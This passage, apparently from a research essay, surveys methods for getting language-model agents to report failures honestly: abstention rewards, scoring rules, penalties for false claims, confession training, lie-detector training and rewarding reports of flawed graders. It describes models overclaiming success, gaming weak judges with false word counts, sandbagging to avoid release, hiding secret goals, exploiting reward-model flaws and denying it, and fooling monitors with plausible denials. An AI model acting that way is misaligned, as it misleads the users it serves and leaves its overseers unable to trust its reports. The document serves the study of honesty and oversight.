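The method partly worked. As the stated target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model went from declining about 19% of questions to about 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%. The model could answer only about 5% of the obscure factual questions in SimpleQA-Verified, and its accuracy on that set fell short of the target by 38 points on average.

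A penalty can also make a model decline questions it can answer correctly. Che and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points on average. They tracked 500 easy questions that the model answered correctly 94–97% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training steps, the model's median probability of choosing to answer them fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When they removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000.

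The model had learned from the hard questions to stop answering in general. Because it hardly ever answered, it no longer received the rewards that would have corrected it. Training usually includes a term that pulls a model back towards its original behaviour, but Che and colleagues prove that this pull weakens by the same factor. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model took more than 6,000 steps to recover. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards zero as the wrong answers disappear, so the training curve looks like progress.

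### Rewarding an accurate estimate

A developer can instead ask the agent to estimate its chance of success and score that estimate. Let y be 1 if the grader passes the work and 0 if it doesn't, and let x be the chance that the agent states. The Brier rule gives 1 − (y − x)² points. If the true chance of passing is A, the average score is 1 − A(1 − A) − (x − A)². This is highest when x equals A, so overstating and understating the chance both lower the average score. If the true chance is 30%, an agent that states 30% earns 0.79 points on average, and one that states 90% earns 0.43.

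An agent gets the most reward by stating the chance that the grader will pass its work. In the earlier example, an agent with a 10% chance of being right would do best to state 27.5%, because the grader passes a fifth of failed work.

The Brier rule alone also gives the agent a reason to do worse work. An agent that does nothing and states a 0% chance of success earns 1 point, while one that attempts the task and honestly states a 30% chance earns 0.79 on average. Che and colleagues show that adding a reward of more than 1 point for success always makes better work score higher. With 2 points added for success, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and doing nothing still earns 1.

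The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way answered every question during training, and afterwards only answers above a confidence threshold were shown. The share of questions above the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. But the confidence came from a simple readout of the model's internal state, so the experiment didn't test what the model would state in words.

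An agent may also fail to act on a good estimate. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) describes agents that write down what they believe before each action. Rewarding only those statements didn't teach the agents when to continue and when to answer. A refund agent could similarly record a 5% chance of success and still tell the customer the money is on its way.

### Penalising false claims

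A penalty affects only the false claims that the grader can catch. A program can easily check "I ran the tests", but "I reviewed the fix carefully" is much harder to check.

Suppose an agent's fix has failed. If the agent claims to have run the tests, the grader catches it 90% of the time. If it claims to have reviewed the fix carefully, the grader catches it 10% of the time. An uncaught claim earns 1 point, a caught one loses 1, and admitting failure earns 0.3. The claim about tests averages −0.8, and the claim about the review averages 0.8. Raising the penalty to 5 lowers these averages to −4.4 and 0.4, so the vaguer claim still earns more than admitting failure. Admitting failure earns more only if the penalty is above 6. At lower penalties, an agent could switch from the first claim to the second, and the developer would see far fewer caught claims even though the agent was just as dishonest.

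*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) reports that training with a lie detector can make a model honest or teach it to evade the detector. The training data favoured lies less often when the detector caught more of them. A model that copied the preferred answers would lie 5% of the time if the detector caught every lie and 73% if it caught none.

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, set out four criteria for penalties that a program can verify:

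- The penalty applies to a specific action that a program can recognise, and never to a mere lack of progress.
- The reward for the outcome remains the main reason to do the task.
- The agent earns credit for the acceptable alternative as well as losing points for the forbidden action.
- The agent already takes the acceptable action sometimes early in training, and can't easily fake it.

One experiment tested a penalty for destructive commands, such as deleting a database, on a 4-billion-parameter model doing command-line tasks. Over five runs, the agent averaged 0.66 violations per task with the penalty and 3.71 without it. The penalised agent also issued about three times as many productive commands, so it hadn't simply become passive. It completed 9.7% of tasks, compared with 12.2% without the penalty. That difference is within the range of noise, but both rates are too low to show how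 the penalty would affect a capable agent. In a separate experiment, using a penalty without an outcome reward reduced task success to zero in every run.

Li and Shi penalised actions rather than claims, but their criteria apply fairly well to claims too. Saying "All tests pass" in a run with no test command is specific enough for a program to catch, particularly if the agent has to list its checks in a fixed format. An accurate "I did not run the tests" would earn the matching credit. If an agent never admits a gap in its work, a few example runs that end with such an admission would help.

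The first criterion covers only what an agent does, so a penalty based on it would apply to false statements but miss reports that don't mention unfinished work, like many in OverclaimBench. The developer could partly fix this by requiring the report to list every file the agent didn't open, since an incomplete list would be a false statement.

### The cost in completed tasks

In the question-answering experiments, agents rewarded for admitting failure usually gave fewer right answers. The three-valued reward led to 6 to 10 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the two-valued one. Among the search agents that had learned from examples, the adapted reward led to about 2 fewer, and the fixed reward of 0.8 led to nearly 13 fewer.

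But some of those lost answers were lucky guesses, and a model can guess less without losing any skill. He et al. checked this by setting the confidence target to zero, which tells the model to answer everything. Their 4-billion-parameter model then got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only to be right. At 30 billion parameters, the figures were 64.1% and 64.0%. On contest mathematics, low targets removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones. Wei et al. trained their Llama model only on factual questions, but its score on school mathematics also rose slightly, from 83.0% to 84.6%.

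The evidence therefore suggests that an agent loses little skill under a well-chosen reward, but a badly chosen one can stop it from trying at all. Almost all of this evidence comes from models of up to 30 billion parameters answering questions, where the model must either give an answer or admit that it doesn't know. A coding agent can instead hand over its best attempt and say in the same message that two tests still fail. If the developer scores the work and the admission separately, the agent can admit the failures without losing points for its work. Training on *confessions*, in which the model reports its own shortcomings after the task, uses this kind of separate scoring.

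## Grading the report separately from the work

In December 2025, Manas Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method called *confessions*. The model answers as usual, then writes a second report that is rewarded only for its honesty.

### How confession training works

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes the procedure, which runs as follows in training:

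1. The model does the task and gives its answer. A grader scores the answer for the usual qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
2. A system message, which is an instruction from the developer rather than the user, asks for a confession about that answer.
3. The model lists every instruction and goal the answer should have met, including implied ones. It then assesses whether the answer met each of them, and finally lists any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.
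4. A separate reward model scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are all there.
5. Training applies this second score only to the confession. It doesn't change the score for the answer.

After the failed refund, an honest confession would list the agent's two tasks, issuing the refund and telling the customer what happened, mark both as failed, and cite the payment error. If the task grader had already accepted the false claim, the agent would keep the point it earned for that claim and also earn the confession reward.

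Grading a confession doesn't require knowing in advance whether the answer met the instructions. The grader scores how well the confession explains and supports its own assessment of the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that developers can therefore add confessions to all their ordinary training tasks, without building special tests of honesty.

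### Why an honest confession should pay

Suppose the agent has failed and claimed success. The confession grader accepts an honest admission with probability a and a false denial with probability d, and either earns 1 point if accepted. The task score is the same either way, so admitting the failure earns more on average than denying it when a is larger than d.

Barak and colleagues give the example of a hard programming task on which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing the tests and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick has the higher expected reward. In the confession that follows, a false denial might also fool the grader half the time, but admitting the trick earns more if the grader accepts the admission more than half the time. They compare the confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and keep the reward from the trick.

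They expect the confession grader to accept honest admissions more often than false denials, because the model can show exactly how it cheated, and checking one reported fault is easier than searching an answer for every possible fault. Even if the grader is lenient, accepting 95% of honest admissions and 80% of false denials, honesty earns 0.15 points more on average. By contrast, with a single score and no penalty, a task grader that passed 80% of failed work left no workable reward for admitting failure.

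But this separation doesn't change the reward for the final message. If the task grader is lenient, the agent still gets the most reward by misleading the customer and then confessing to the developer.

The developer also has to leave the task score unchanged after reading the confession, though it may be tempting to lower it. Suppose a false claim has earned 1 point, and the developer takes that point back whenever the agent confesses. If the confession grader gives 1 point to 95% of admissions and 20% of denials, the agent averages 0.95 points for admitting the failure and 1.2 for denying it.

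### What confession training changed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks unlike those in training. The tests were meant to provoke misbehaviour such as cheating on graders, breaking instructions, inventing facts and scheming. On average across the tests, the model misbehaved and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

That figure appears to be a share of all responses, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. The model failed to confess 11% of its misbehaviour if it misbehaved in 40% of responses, but 44% if it misbehaved in only 10%. OpenAI attributes almost all of the missed confessions to confusion, from either ambiguous instructions or the model not noticing its mistake.

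In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weak judge for both rewards. In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge missed more of the failed answers. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly all its failures.

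The false word counts are close to false claims of success, since they imply that the answer meets a requirement it doesn't. The experiment is therefore good evidence that confessions can stay honest while a gameable reward makes the main answer less honest. It is weaker evidence that confession training caused the improvement, because the team didn't train a comparison model on the same task without it.

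Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. After misbehaving, the trained model was more likely to report that the behaviour had broken a specific instruction and less likely to report being unsure whether the behaviour had occurred.

In one test, though, the model seemed to confess less often after training. The test measured sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, by telling the model that a score above 50% would stop its release. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below 50%. A user would learn that the work was wrong, but a developer wouldn't learn the motive, which is more worrying.

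Whether the training made the model more honest is debatable. GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without it, and the team found no deliberate omissions in the model's incorrect confessions from before or after training. The trained model may only have been more thorough. That would still be useful, but it would be little evidence of how the training would affect an agent with a strong habit of hiding its failures.

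### Faults that are hard to explain or notice

The confession grader is also a judge, so it rewards lying if a false denial convinces it more often than the truth does. Suppose an agent has altered a measurement so subtly that the grader would accept a denial 99% of the time. The honest explanation is complicated, and the grader misunderstands it 5% of the time. Denying the change then earns 0.99 points on average, and admitting it earns 0.95.

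A critic replying to Barak and colleagues expects this problem to grow as models become more capable. The critic worries about agents that do something a person would struggle to notice and then, when asked, say what a person would conclude from the visible evidence. The evaluation simulator described by Friedl and colleagues behaves the same way. Checking such a confession is as hard as checking the original work. The critic does expect confessions to help with blatant cheating in the nearer future.

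An agent also can't confess a failure it hasn't noticed. If it misread a renewal clause in one of the supplier contracts, it may sincerely report that all twelve rows are right. The fixed format can hide other faults. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might answer developers' questions honestly but leave out problems they didn't think to ask about.

Reading a model's private reasoning may catch some of those problems. In an early comparison, a monitor that used confessions often did worse than one that read the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Many of the tests measured whether a hint had influenced the model rather than whether the model had done something wrong, so they weren't ideal for evaluating confessions. Confessions also worked when the model answered without written reasoning, where a monitor that relies on reasoning would have nothing to read.

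### Training models to admit false answers

Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained GPT-4.1 to correct itself on simple factual questions. They used example conversations, without a reward model. Each of the 385 questions appeared twice, once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. After each answer, the user asked whether it was true, and the model learned to reply honestly.

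They then gave the model long tasks with a secret second goal. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors but use only American Airlines, even though other airlines were far cheaper. They told it to keep this goal confidential. When questioned afterwards, the original GPT-4.1 never admitted to having a secret goal. The trained model admitted it so reliably that questioning detected secret goals with an F1 of 0.98, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of cases. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task.

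This is a surprisingly large effect for 770 short examples, but it seems to depend on the odd choice to also train the model to give the wrong answers. When Li and colleagues trained it only on the admissions and supplied the wrong answers as context, detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and questioning revealed no details on any of them.

Their explanation is that the original model had little dishonesty to correct. When asked about its answers, it already judged them accurately 99% of the time. Training it only to give wrong answers reduced this to 72% (guessing would score 50%), which left room for training on admissions to make it more honest. If this is right, a developer who trains an agent to admit failures it would have admitted anyway shouldn't expect it to become more honest elsewhere. The training needs to include runs in which the agent would otherwise have hidden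 the failure.

The admissions also had to match what the model believed. Li and colleagues used difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to call its mistaken answers false removed most of the benefit, while training it to call them true restored much of it. This suggests a drawback to grading every agent confession against the end state. If an agent believes its refund went through, rewarding it only for saying the refund failed would train it to contradict its belief.

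Part of the effect may be disobedience rather than honesty, since admitting the goal meant breaking an instruction to keep it secret. When system instructions conflicted with the user's, the trained model followed the system instructions 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the result but wasn't the main cause.

### A separate channel or a more honest model

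In a November 2025 study, Anthropic compared several ways of making models honest. Training on self-reports raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five settings unlike the training data. Three of the settings used models that had learned to lie about particular facts, and those facts weren't in the self-report training data. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study, reports that more general honesty training did better, raising the average to 65%.

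The Anthropic researchers also trained models to be honest in a separate, specially marked part of the response. This worked no better than making the models more honest overall and then asking for an answer in that format. The models lied inside the marked part about the same facts they lied about elsewhere. So a label and a separate reward may not be enough to keep dishonest habits out of a confession. OpenAI's tests don't rule this out, because the team chose them to provoke bad behaviour in the answer rather than lies in the confession.

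In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) separate the weights as well. They train a reviewer as an adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can switch on and off. The adapter is off while the model answers and on during the review, so training the reviewer can't change the answer.

They tested this on a version of Llama 3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented flaws in a reward model and to deny doing so. One such flaw was rewarding answers that mentioned countries' populations, even when the populations were irrelevant.

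| Reviewer | Exploiting answers caught | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the adapter | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The model with the best adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The ordinary Llama model had no information about the invented flaws, so the large gap between it and the adapter suggests that the reviewer used knowledge the model had been hiding. Another adapter, trained without any examples about exploiting rewards, did almost as well. These results are impressive, although Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best of several prompts.

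### Carry-over to the final message

The user still reads the original final message. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it. A confession helps the user only if somebody acts on it or the training also makes the final message more honest.

Confession training might make the final message somewhat more honest too, because it changes the same weights that produce that message. The Anthropic result also shows that training a model to be honest about one set of questions can make it more honest about others. But that training was on the model's ordinary replies, and the five settings didn't measure what agents write at the end of a task when a false claim can still earn a reward.

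Other results are less encouraging. In the word-count experiment, confessions improved while the main answers increasingly misled the judge. In *Spilling the Beans*, the trained model pursued its secret goals and avoided detection about as often as it had before training. The switchable adapter is designed so that honesty training on the report cannot carry over to the work.

*A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (Rocchia, 2026) tested a related idea without any training. GPT-5.6-sol read 100 logs in which an agent had made a broad database query and never received the results. The model then had to answer a question that only the missing results could settle. Some prompts asked it to attach a structured record with a section for anything unresolved.

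The record mentioned the missing results in only 30 of the 100 cases, and the written answer also mentioned them in all 30. In the other 70, the answer did not mention them and the record stated that nothing remained open. When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any results were missing, it answered yes for every log, so it could recognise the problem.

A simple instruction to be honest changed the ordinary answer much more, reducing the number of answers that left out the problem from 73 to 9. Most of the other answers mentioned the missing results but still used the old data. The unrewarded record differs from a confession in several ways; for example, the model wrote it together with the answer. Still, adding a field for unresolved problems evidently doesn't ensure that the model will use it. These counts rely on a language-model judge, which agreed well with a human check on whether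 an answer mentioned the problem.

A developer could show the confession to the customer, who would read that the refund had failed just below a message saying it had succeeded. It would be better to know whether confession training improves the message itself. OpenAI already compared its model with a control trained the same way but without confessions. Comparing the two models' final messages on tasks that both fail would test for this improvement, especially if the task grader accepts some false claims.

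### Rewarding reports of a flawed grader

In *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable*, Roger Dearnaley proposes rewarding agents for exposing graders that can be fooled. During training, an agent could report that a task is open to cheating, and an accepted report would earn more than passing the task, perhaps 110% of the normal reward. Dearnaley hasn't tested the idea.

To support its report, the agent would explain the flaw and submit two nearly identical answers. Both would clearly deserve to fail, but the grader would pass the one that uses the flaw. For the refund task, the answers could be the two do-nothing runs from the grader audit, one silent and one announcing success. Several judges would check the report, a person would confirm it, and the developer would then fix or withdraw the task.

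The proposal assumes that an agent able to exploit a flaw can also explain it, and that checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task. If the exploit always works, quietly using it earns 1 point, while reporting it earns 1.1 points if the judges accept the report and nothing if they don't. Reporting therefore earns more on average only if the judges accept more than 91% of true reports. A bonus of 50% would lower that threshold to 67%, but it would also increase the reward for false reports. With that bonus, on a task the agent can do only 5% of the time, a false report that the judges accept 10% of the time would earn an average of 0.15 points, three times as much as an honest attempt.

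Dearnaley suggests several safeguards. Some tasks would have no known flaw, to catch agents that make false reports. Others would contain a planted flaw, and agents that used it without reporting it would receive a large penalty. After an occasional mistaken report, the agent would get the same task again without the option to report it.

The scheme also relies on valid reports being rare enough for people to check quickly. They may not be that rare early in training, since audits have found many flaws in existing benchmarks, although many reports would probably describe the same flaw. Dearnaley acknowledges that training agents to look for flaws could also make them better at exploiting those flaws.

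A developer could avoid some of the problems with the bonus by asking for the report after the task and scoring it separately, as with confessions. The agent would then lose no reward by revealing the flaw, so the reward for reporting it wouldn't have to exceed the reward for exploiting it. But the agent would still earn the point for the exploit until the developer fixed the task or dropped the run from training.
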